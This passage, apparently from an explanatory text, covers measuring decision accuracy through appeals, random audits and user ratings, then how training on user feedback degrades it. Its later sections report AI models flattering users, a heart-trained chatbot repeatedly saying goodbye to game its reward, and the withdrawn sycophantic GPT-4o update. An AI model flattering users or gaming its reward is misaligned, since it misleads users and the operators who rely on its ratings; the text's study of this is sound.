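The refusals example would pass the check. Its 900 genuine reversals are 0.9 percent of all refusals, which is within a 3 percent budget, even though 5 percent of the refusals are wrong. Only 18 percent of the wrong refusals are reversed, because 20 percent of the people wrongly refused file an appeal and 90 percent of those win. At these rates, genuine reversals would exceed the budget only if more than 16.7 percent of refusals were wrong.

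Sometimes the check can't detect a problem. If only 25,000 of a million removals can be appealed, reversals can't exceed 2.5 percent of removals, however many were wrong. Reversals are also limited when almost nobody appeals. For health plans sold on the US insurance marketplace, MoneyGeek's *ACA Insurers Still Reject 1 in 5 Claims* puts internal appeals at under 0.2 percent of denied claims.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore want organisations to distinguish between finding no contradiction and being unable to find one. Organisations should decide before looking at the data how much of a group must be open to appeal for the check to be meaningful. A generous error budget also makes the check less likely to reveal a problem, and readers could see this if the organisation had to publish its budget.

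The paper reports no data. Agarwal and colleagues propose a test on real records but have not run it, on Meta's records or anyone else's. They concede that the method would be valid but useless if reversals were far below the error budget everywhere. Reversals seem quite likely to be that low where few people appeal. The method is more promising for services such as the shopping platforms that reversed most of the decisions their users contested, although reversals that followed new documents would not count.

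### Granting fewer appeals

An organisation can also use appeal results to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the agency in the example defines its accuracy as the share of refusals that nobody has overturned. With 995 reversals, its accuracy is 99.0 percent. If its reviewers become half as willing to correct a wrong refusal, as in the third row of the table, the figure rises to 99.5 percent. If they reject every appeal, it rises to 100 percent. In all three cases, 95 percent of the original refusals are correct, and more people are left with a wrong decision each time the figure rises.

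This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A manager whose bonus depends on the accuracy figure may sincerely believe that reviewers are too lenient. A shorter deadline, a harder-to-find form, or any other change that makes people give up has the same effect.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the organisation controls almost everything that determines whether their check finds a problem, including how strictly it judges appeals. They argue that someone outside the organisation should fix these settings in advance, and that any fall in the number of reversals needs an explanation. Setting r₁ with test appeals would help, because an organisation that had become stricter would grant fewer of the appeals it should grant.

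### What the Digital Services Act lets platforms call accuracy

The DSA requires platforms that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the software (Article 15), but it doesn't define accuracy.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) explain in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* why the ordinary meaning of accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, doesn't work. If 1 percent of a million posts break the rules, software that removes nothing is right about 990,000 of them, so it is 99 percent accurate. Wei and colleagues add that the law doesn't specify which posts a platform should test or whose judgement counts as correct. They recommend measuring precision and recall from random samples.

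The EU's common reporting template partly follows this approach. It asks for accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, and for the method behind each figure. A reader can now find out where a number came from. But the template still lets platforms choose, and Agarwal and colleagues identify three possible bases:

| Basis for the figure | Cost to the platform | Could appeal results contradict it? |
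|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions not overturned after a complaint | Almost none, because the records exist | No, because it is calculated from appeal results |
| Experts re-examine a random sample of removed posts | Substantial and recurring | Yes |
| A description in words | None | No, because there is no figure |

The easiest figure to produce therefore also improves when a platform grants fewer complaints. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn's study of Instagram's disclosures, documents labels with different meanings, including "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate". Anyone who ranked platforms by figures with these different labels would be comparing different quantities.

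The DSA also doesn't require platforms to set an accuracy target before they report the accuracy they achieved, so there is no error budget for reversals to exceed. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target for each group of decisions, set in advance and independently of complaints.

They anticipate the objection that a platform would choose a target it could not miss, and propose requiring it to publish the target it uses internally. That would be hard to enforce from outside, and a platform might respond by relaxing its internal target too. A platform could also redefine the group of decisions instead of changing the target, so it would have to commit to both. A simpler first step would be to forbid accuracy figures calculated from complaints, which would remove the incentive even if no platform declared a target.

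Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most significant innovations because platforms' own disclosures have been so hard to verify. An auditor with access to the records could check whether each reversal matches a removal in the published total, which outsiders can't do.

### Checking a random sample

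A random audit sample does not depend on who appeals. In the refusals example, the agency could pick 1,000 of the 100,000 refusals at random and have reviewers re-examine them. If the reviewers judged every case correctly, they would find about 50 errors, and the agency could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. At 20 minutes a case, this would take 333 hours, about a fifth of one reviewer's working year.

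The US Department of Labor has required states to audit denied unemployment claims since 2001. Its *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains the method. Each week every state draws a random sample of its denials, aiming for 150 a year of each of three kinds. A monetary denial means the person earned too little or worked too few hours to qualify. A separation denial concerns how they lost their job, and a nonseparation denial concerns anything else, such as whether they were looking for work. Investigators then gather evidence again from claimants, employers and others instead of just rereading the file.

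*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a National Employment Law Project brief, reports that between 9 and 19 percent of all denials over the past ten years were improper. In 2023, 11.3 percent of monetary denials were improper, or about 161,000 of 1.43 million. The rate was 25.6 percent in California and 34.8 percent in Georgia, but these state figures are rough because they come from 134 and 146 cases, respectively. The 95 percent confidence interval for Georgia is about 27 to 43 percent.

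The same data show that generalising from contested cases is misleading. In about a third of monetary denials, the state had already recalculated the person's earnings before the investigators arrived. Of these denials, 22 percent were improper, compared with 6 percent of the rest. O'Rourke suggests that states recalculate in harder cases, such as when wage records are incomplete or the worker notices a mistake. Recalculations are not appeals, but looking only at these cases would have put the error rate at about twice its true level.

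The department also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the state had already corrected or that an appeal had reversed. The gap between the two rates shows how many mistakes the ordinary process had caught by then. The adjusted rate shows how many remained, which an overturn rate does not.

#### What the sample misses

In the department's 2024 figures, investigators completed about 98 percent of the sampled cases, but they did not interview the claimant in 56 percent of monetary cases, 50 percent of separation cases and 41 percent of nonseparation cases. If only the claimant knew the missing fact, the investigators probably didn't find it.

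Investigators also check only the reason for the denial, such as that the person quit their job. The sample contains only people who received a decision, so it leaves out anyone who gave up partway through the application. The published categories show why the state denied a claim but not whether software or a clerk made the decision, so an agency would have to sample its software's decisions separately to get an error rate for them.

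The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 2023 the department found some error in 97.5 percent of California's monetary denials, but only 25.6 percent of the denials were improper. In most of the other cases, the state had made a mistake in its procedure for considering a worker's more recent wages, but the worker did not qualify anyway. A report could accurately give either percentage as the error rate.

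Any audit has trouble measuring error rates in small groups. A platform that sampled 1,000 removals at random would get about 20 from a language that accounts for 2 percent of them, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The Department of Labor handles this by sampling the same number of each kind of denial and weighting the results by how common each kind is. The audit costs more with each group the organisation wants to measure.

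### An audit that corrected nothing

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, hears appeals from veterans whose claims the department has refused. Its judges decide these appeals without software, but the Board's attempt to audit their decisions is the best-studied example of how an audit can fail.

From 2003 to 2016, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions courts reversed.

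*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the review worked. Because the Board had chosen cases for review at random, the veterans in reviewed cases should have been about as willing to appeal as the others, and the court should have been equally strict with both. In the formula, a₁, a₂, r₁ and r₂ were the same for both groups, so a difference in appeals or reversals would have shown the effect of the review. There was no appreciable difference in either.

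Appeal results are useful for showing whether one group is better than the other when people were assigned to the groups at random, though they can't provide either group's error rate. An organisation could compare two versions of its software the same way, as long as neither version affects how easy it is to appeal.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because the Board's accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. The more errors the attorneys recorded, the worse the Board's accuracy looked. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames, who had once run the review office, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress (2019).

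SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* states that the Board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62 percent more cases than the year before. The Board's definition of an error helps to explain the figure. Testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Curda (2023) reported in *VA Disability Benefits* that the attorneys look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". They tell the judge about an error only if most of them and their chief agree, and the judge can ignore them. The GAO could not verify the Board's accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined because the Board had lost data.

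The definition can also make accuracy look too low, as GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had found at the Board. In both periods the sample was supposed to be the objective part, and the dispute was about what the reviewers counted.

### When an audit and appeals disagree

According to Curda, the court above the Board sent back about 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed to it over three years, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80 percent of all the Board's decisions were wrong. But the court's rate can still be compared with the Board's own figure.

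The Board's accuracy rate of 94 percent allows for errors in 6 percent of its decisions. If veterans took a hypothetical 8 percent of all decisions to the court, the court would have sent back 80 percent of those, or 6.4 percent of all Board decisions, which is more than the accuracy rate allows. The most likely explanation would be that the court and the Board's attorneys define errors differently, since the court may send back a decision for a poor explanation that an attorney might call "debatable" in a colleague's work.

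Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They found that the first check they built, a natural way to combine the two kinds of evidence, can't test the quality of decisions. It raises an alarm when reversals exceed the largest number of errors that is plausible given the audit results.

Suppose an audit of a million removals finds that 4 to 6 percent are wrong, or at most 60,000. If 47,000 removals are reversed, there is no alarm because the total is below that limit. If the software gets worse and the audit correctly finds that 9 to 11 percent are wrong, the limit rises to 110,000, and even 90,000 reversals won't cause an alarm. Because the limit rises with the errors, the alarm goes off only if the audit is wrong or the two sets of records don't match. The alarm is useful for detecting those problems, but an organisation's decisions could get steadily worse for years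 without setting it off. To find out whether quality is acceptable, the organisation has to compare the audit's result with a target.

### People wrongly favoured

The methods described so far miss people who got something they should not have, because those people don't appeal and an audit of refusals leaves them out. Finding them requires reviewing a separate sample of favourable decisions.

Each year, for the Department of Labor, every state samples 360 to 480 unemployment payments, and investigators check everything that affects whether the person was entitled to that week's money. The sample covers both overpayments and underpayments, whereas a record of successful appeals would reveal few of the overpayments. In Michigan, where software had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, the state agency says that about 21 percent of its payments in 2025 were incorrect, according to Moody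 on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*.

In content moderation, reports from other users reveal some of the violations a system missed. Suppose a platform removes a million posts in some category, and later removes another 140,000 that it had left up until someone reported them. Even if all of the first million removals were correct, the platform initially caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 posts that broke the rules, so its recall was no higher than 88 percent. If it had promised 95 percent, it missed its target. Agarwal and colleagues derive this limit from the same reasoning as their minimum for wrong removals, and it also holds however few people report posts.

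The calculation underestimates recall if the million leaves out posts that the platform removed another way, such as by closing whole accounts. Like appeals, reports can't show that recall is good, because a platform with few reports may have few bad posts or few users who bother to report them.

This method also depends on someone seeing the wrongly favourable decision and objecting to it. Readers may report a hateful post that was wrongly left up, but hardly anyone notices when an agency approves a benefit claim it should have rejected.

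Lending has the opposite problem. Lenders eventually discover wrong approvals when loans go unpaid, but nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. An audit of refused applications can show that the lender misread Elena's file, but not that she would have repaid. To find out how many people like her repay, the lender would have to approve some randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and accept the loss on those who default.

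## What do simple user ratings measure?

Auditing a random sample takes time and expertise, while a thumbs-up button requires almost none of either and collects opinions every day. But dissatisfied people tend to rate more often than satisfied ones, and people can be satisfied with an answer that is wrong. Databricks' *Collect user feedback*, a software company's guide for developers, therefore overstates the value of ratings when it says that user feedback provides "ground truth about your application's performance".

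### Buttons, stars and comment boxes

Microsoft's guideline on feedback advises designers to let people rate each output separately. Designers can offer two buttons, a scale such as five stars, a short questionnaire or a text box. Unlike a general satisfaction score, a rating of one answer shows developers which answer the user was judging.

Most of the pitfalls Microsoft lists are misunderstandings. People may not know that they can give feedback, what the options mean, which output they are rating or what the company will do with the rating. In some settings, such as driving, stopping to rate something is dangerous. Microsoft also warns of reporting bias, in which people with moderate views don't give feedback.

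In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76 percent had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but only 29 percent had written a comment. The researchers looked for people who had given feedback, so the survey overstates how common it is. Among 78 who had given no feedback on the site, about a third did not know they could. Daily users were more likely to press the buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Commenters mostly wanted to improve the system. Few wanted to raise a social or ethical concern, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harm.

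The wording of a rating question matters because "Was this relevant?", "Was this helpful?" and "Was this correct?" ask for different judgements. Someone who asks a chatbot when the benefits office opens can see at once that the answer is relevant, but if it is wrong, she finds out only when she arrives and the office is closed. If the chatbot asks for a rating immediately, she will probably press thumbs up. In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, she could not have changed her rating the next day.

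Placement probably affects who answers too. An always-visible button mostly attracts people with strong feelings, while a question at the end of a conversation misses those who left in frustration. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a design guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends opening a box with further questions when someone presses thumbs down. Developers then learn what went wrong, but complaining takes more work than praising, which may discourage some people.

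### How 80 percent becomes 50 percent

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 80 percent of them are good. People rate 1 percent of the good answers and 4 percent of the bad ones, always correctly. The operator receives 80 thumbs up (1 percent of 8,000) and 80 thumbs down (4 percent of 2,000). The approval rate is 50 percent, 30 points below the actual share of good answers.

If the operator knew how likely people were to rate each kind of answer, it could correct the result by dividing each rating by that chance. Each thumbs up would count as 100 answers (1 ÷ 0.01) and each thumbs down as 25 (1 ÷ 0.04). The 80 thumbs up would then represent 8,000 good answers and the 80 thumbs down 2,000 bad ones, so the share of good answers would again be 80 percent.

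The operator rarely knows these chances, just as an agency rarely knows how many wrongly refused people didn't appeal. All of the following would produce 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down:

| Answers that are good | Good answers that people rate | Bad answers that people rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 16% |

A change in approval is ambiguous for the same reason. If the operator makes the thumbs-down button easier to find and people start rating 8 percent of the bad answers, approval falls to 33 percent even though the answers are no worse.

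*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a working system whose user ratings suggested a quality of 34 percent, when the corrected figure was 83 percent. In the simple model above, people would have to rate bad answers more than nine times as often as good ones to produce that gap. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, took these figures from their own earlier publication.

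Morandi and Viswanathan's method sorts answers by topic, estimates approval within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all answers instead of its share of ratings. If people complain a lot about billing, this stops billing from dominating the average. The weighting doesn't help if people rate bad billing answers more often than good ones, so they add rough assumptions about how often people press each button. They tested the method on simulated ratings, treating another model's scores as the truth. With the assumptions, their estimates came within 4 to 13 points of the true figure, while versions with only weak assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points.

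Morandi and Viswanathan think an operator can get these assumptions from its own rating counts, but this seems optimistic. In the example, the counts are equal, which would suggest that people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers, when they are actually four times as likely to rate a bad one.

A small audit can estimate the share of answers that are good. If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen answers and find 320 good ones, the true share is probably between 76 and 84 percent. The operator can then compare this with the user ratings, work out that people are about four times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and use that ratio to interpret later ratings. The calculation goes out of date when the rating buttons change or different people start using the system.

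### Asking people at random

An operator can pick answers at random and ask users about them instead of waiting for them to press a button. The operator then controls whom it asks, but users still decide whether to reply.

Suppose the chatbot asks for ratings on about 1,000 of its 10,000 answers, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. If 20 percent of the people who got a good answer reply, and 30 percent of the people who got a bad one, the operator receives 160 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. The approval rate is then 73 percent, which is much closer to the true 80 percent than 50 percent is.

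But the operator has heard nothing about 780 of the answers. If all of those were bad, only 16 percent of the answers would be good, and if all of them were good, 94 percent would be. Neither extreme is plausible, but the operator can't rule them out from the ratings alone. With reply rates of 60 and 70 percent, approval would be 77 percent and the possible range would narrow to between 48 and 86 percent.

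Getting that many people to reply is difficult. A prompt that blocks the screen would raise the reply rate, but some people would press whichever button closed it fastest. It may be better to contact a random sample of the people who didn't reply and check whether their opinions differ from those of the people who did.

### Clicks, reading time and repeated questions

Non-response matters less with implicit feedback, but operators have to interpret it. The classic research on how to do so concerns search engines.

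In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students searching Google. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. To test whether this was because the first result was usually better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and had judges compare the results' relevance.

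In a study by Joachims and colleagues, when judges preferred the first search result shown, students clicked it alone 34 times and the second alone twice. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked the first alone 15 times and the second alone nine times. The researchers called this trust bias. They also reversed the whole list for some students, who then clicked on less relevant results than the others did. A click therefore depends on a result's position and the other results available, as well as its quality.

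Clicks are more reliable for comparing results. The eye tracking showed that people mostly read from the top down, so someone who clicks the third result but not the second has probably seen both and preferred the third. On ordinary results pages, these comparisons matched a judge's preference 81 percent of the time. The judges agreed with each other 90 percent of the time, and guesses would have matched 50 percent of the time.

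*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* points out a flaw in these comparisons. They always favour a lower result over a higher one, so a search engine could satisfy all of them by reversing its list. The solution is to randomise the order. If the engine shows each of two neighbouring results first half the time, neither benefits from its position, and the one with more clicks is probably better.

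Another approach estimates how many people look at each position. Suppose 90 percent look at the first result and 9 percent click it, while 30 percent look at the fifth and 6 percent click it. Of the people who looked at each result, 10 percent clicked the first and 20 percent the fifth, so the fifth is probably more relevant. This is the same correction as weighting ratings, and it also depends on the operator's estimate. Because that estimate may not hold for every search, *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) lets the effect of position vary by query.

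Reading time is harder to interpret. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them, and another in which reading time was a weak indicator of relevance because it varied so much between people and tasks.

Chatbot operators use similar signals. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, lists reading time, copying an answer, accepting a suggestion and retrying a question, and warns that such signals are ambiguous. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so the user can't skip one answer and choose another, and the operator loses the comparison that made clicks useful. Operators can recover that comparison by showing two answers in random order and asking which is better.

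A repeated question is perhaps the best substitute for a user rating, although it doesn't always mean the first answer was poor. In web search, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* found that comparisons between results stayed reasonably accurate across a series of rephrased searches.

### Do people prefer accurate answers?

Even if every user left a rating, the ratings would still measure satisfaction, and several recent experiments suggest that people can be more satisfied with a worse answer. Much of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them.

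In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality than other replies and trusted the flattering model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering system, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose one to continue with. The 54.6 percent who picked the flattering one were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have chosen it for its company.

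*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses real ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. When the distortion appeared to have actually happened, the share was still above average for beliefs about reality, but much smaller for value judgements or actions. A possible explanation is that people can regret something they did, but someone who has come to believe a falsehood sees no reason to complain.

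*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to flatter the user mildly or strongly, and the default had no special instructions. In a test where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82 percent of the time, the default 60 percent and the strongly flattering version 9 percent. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the default 4.41. Participants rated the default and the strongly flattering version about the same, although the default had been right far more often in the first test.

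This doesn't quite show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and a policy question often has no correct answer. The instructions for the accuracy-first version also changed its tone as well as its tendency to disagree, and participants may have disliked the tone.

People also like definite answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements. A user may suspect that a specific answer is wrong and still prefer it to a message that the model isn't confident enough to answer. Explaining the refusal did not fully restore satisfaction, so an operator who judged a model by its ratings would penalise it for reporting uncertainty.

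Citations can have a similar effect. In *Search Arena* (2025), people who compared and voted on answers from AI search tools favoured those with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims.

#### Evidence that people do notice

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality was higher for neutral or supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell when replies became heavily flattering. Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) trusted an over-agreeable system less, and one compared it to a "yes man".

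*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. This may differ from the Search Arena result because people judging research answers read them more carefully than people with a passing question.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) offers more direct evidence, because participants judged answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Participants were more confident in a model's answer when it was correct. Ratings therefore probably partly reflect an answer's accuracy, along with its tone, confidence and presentation.

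It isn't always clear what ratings should be compared with. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, human annotators barely agreed on the quality of an interaction. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The judges in the search study agreed far more often, perhaps because they only had to say which of two results looked better.

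The OpenAI study, as quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, also reports that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than others in both direct user feedback and software estimates of user satisfaction. The agreement suggests that both measure satisfaction, but neither shows whether the advice was right.

### What users notice and models miss

An operator that distrusts ratings can use another language model to judge the answers instead. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that these models miss much of what users contribute.

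In one experiment, a strong model answered 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic. Another model inserted four kinds of error into the answers, producing 2,000 faulty ones. The errors reversed a cause and its effect, swapped one name for another, inverted a logical rule, or removed an essential detail, such as the condition in a database command that limits which accounts it deletes. A large and a small model then revised every faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining how to fix the error and once without.

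Don-Yehiya and colleagues also repeated the test with 1,000 complaints they extracted from real conversations. In both tests, they looked at the questions where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which revision was better.

| Test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer when only feedback produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
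| Inserted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every test, but the model judging the answers often failed to choose the one that fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are worse at judging errors they cannot fix themselves. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it was right on 87.7 percent of the questions where it could have corrected the error without feedback, and on 72.2 percent of those where it had needed feedback. The judges also tended to favour changes in style over changes in content.

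This may explain why earlier researchers, who also relied on models to compare the revisions, concluded that such feedback was too noisy to be useful. Model judges have other biases. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model gave higher scores than human raters did to feedback written by a model, and lower scores than they did to feedback written by teaching assistants.

In a smaller test, even telling the models only that their answer was wrong helped them fix more errors. The share fixed rose from 86.3 to 89.7 percent for the large model and from 49.2 to 59.5 percent for the small one. A thumbs down gives roughly the same information, so this result is the best evidence here that simple ratings are worth collecting.

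But the simulated user was always right, because the model that wrote the comments had also inserted the errors. The experiment therefore shows the value of accurate feedback without measuring how often real feedback is accurate. Naveed and Fain's results show the risk of wrong feedback, since their default model gave up many correct answers under pressure.

The real complaints are weaker evidence. A model first discarded complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe, and kept only about 48 percent. The test then measured whether a revision did what the user had asked, and a model that has seen the request is bound to do that more often. When a person checked a sample of these results, agreement with the automated check was poor (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat this measure only as an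 approximation.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are most useful for finding faults. In the example of 10,000 answers, all 80 answers with a thumbs down are bad, whereas 80 random answers would include about 16 bad ones. In practice the precision would be lower, because people also press thumbs down on correct but unwelcome answers. Recall is very low, since 1,920 of the 2,000 bad answers received no rating. Users also can't report faults they don't recognise, such as wrong opening hours.

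Operators can also use ratings, like appeal results, to compare two versions of a system, if they assign users at random and show everyone the same buttons. If a new version gives good answers 85 percent of the time instead of 80, and people's rating habits stay the same, approval rises from 50 to 59 percent. The better version gets the higher approval rate, but the 9-point gap exaggerates the 5-point improvement. With 10,000 answers from each version, there would be only about 150 ratings of each, and a gap that size could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 answers from each, the gap would almost certainly not be due to chance.

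The comparison fails if the new version changes how readily people complain. Suppose the new version is no more accurate but so agreeable that people rate only 2 percent of its bad answers instead of 4 percent. Approval rises to 67 percent, and the operator would choose this version over the one that had really improved. An operator who changes a system's tone, confidence or use of citations should check accuracy separately, particularly if the operator trains the system on the ratings.

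If an operator prompts users at random and the reply rate is high, ratings give a reasonable estimate of how many users are satisfied. For a film recommendation, that is most of what the operator needs to know. But ratings are a poor way to estimate how often a system is right, so when the system gives advice about benefits, somebody has to check a random sample of the answers against the rules.

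## What happens when a system learns from its users' feedback?

Training a system on its users' ratings creates a feedback loop, in which people's responses to the system's outputs change the system and therefore its later outputs. An operator may misjudge its system by relying on ratings, and training on them can build that misjudgement into the system.

### How the loop works

Take the chatbot that gave someone the wrong opening hours for the benefits office:

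1. The chatbot answers thousands of questions.
2. Some users press thumbs up or thumbs down.
3. The operator uses the ratings as labels that mark answers as good or bad, or trains a reward model on them. A reward model is a second model that predicts how users would rate any answer.
4. The operator retrains the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.
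5. The new version gives different answers.
6. Users respond to those answers, which gives the operator new ratings to train on.

A reward model trained on users' ratings applies the tastes of the few people who rate to everyone's answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this produces sycophancy. The reward model learns to associate agreeing with users with good ratings, and training then amplifies the agreement.

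The mix of conversations that users rate can also change between rounds of feedback. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude and found that the share that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. New versions of the model may have contributed. But as a chatbot makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. An operator could mistake this shift for a change in how its chatbot behaves in those conversations.

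Ratings can also affect people without any retraining, as when Uber's software closed drivers' accounts over low customer ratings.

### Why a useful signal degrades

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people start aiming at it. Suppose, with invented figures, that users' scores are the average of an answer's accuracy and its warmth:

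| Version | Accuracy | Warmth | Users' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 4, trained on the score | 76 | 100 | 88 |

The score ranks the first three versions in order of accuracy, because the more accurate versions also give warmer answers. The operator then trains version 4 on the score. Making an answer warmer is easier than making it correct, so the score jumps while accuracy falls.

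In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened about once in every 1,000 messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on hearts, the reward model's scores closely tracked changes in live heart reactions, with a correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect).

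Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

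The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but hearts had become a worse sign of a good conversation. The 28 percent gain was also small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues add that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

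OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the new reward.

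The usual tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the new version with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, so the company was judging the update partly by the same signal that had shaped it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

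OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be difficult, since Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to model than immediate reactions.

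In its fuller account, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some versions early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, reported that in preliminary measurements GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75 percent less often for paying users. OpenAI achieved this partly by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. The score is now a target too, so someone needs to check the results by another method.

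### CharacterFlywheel

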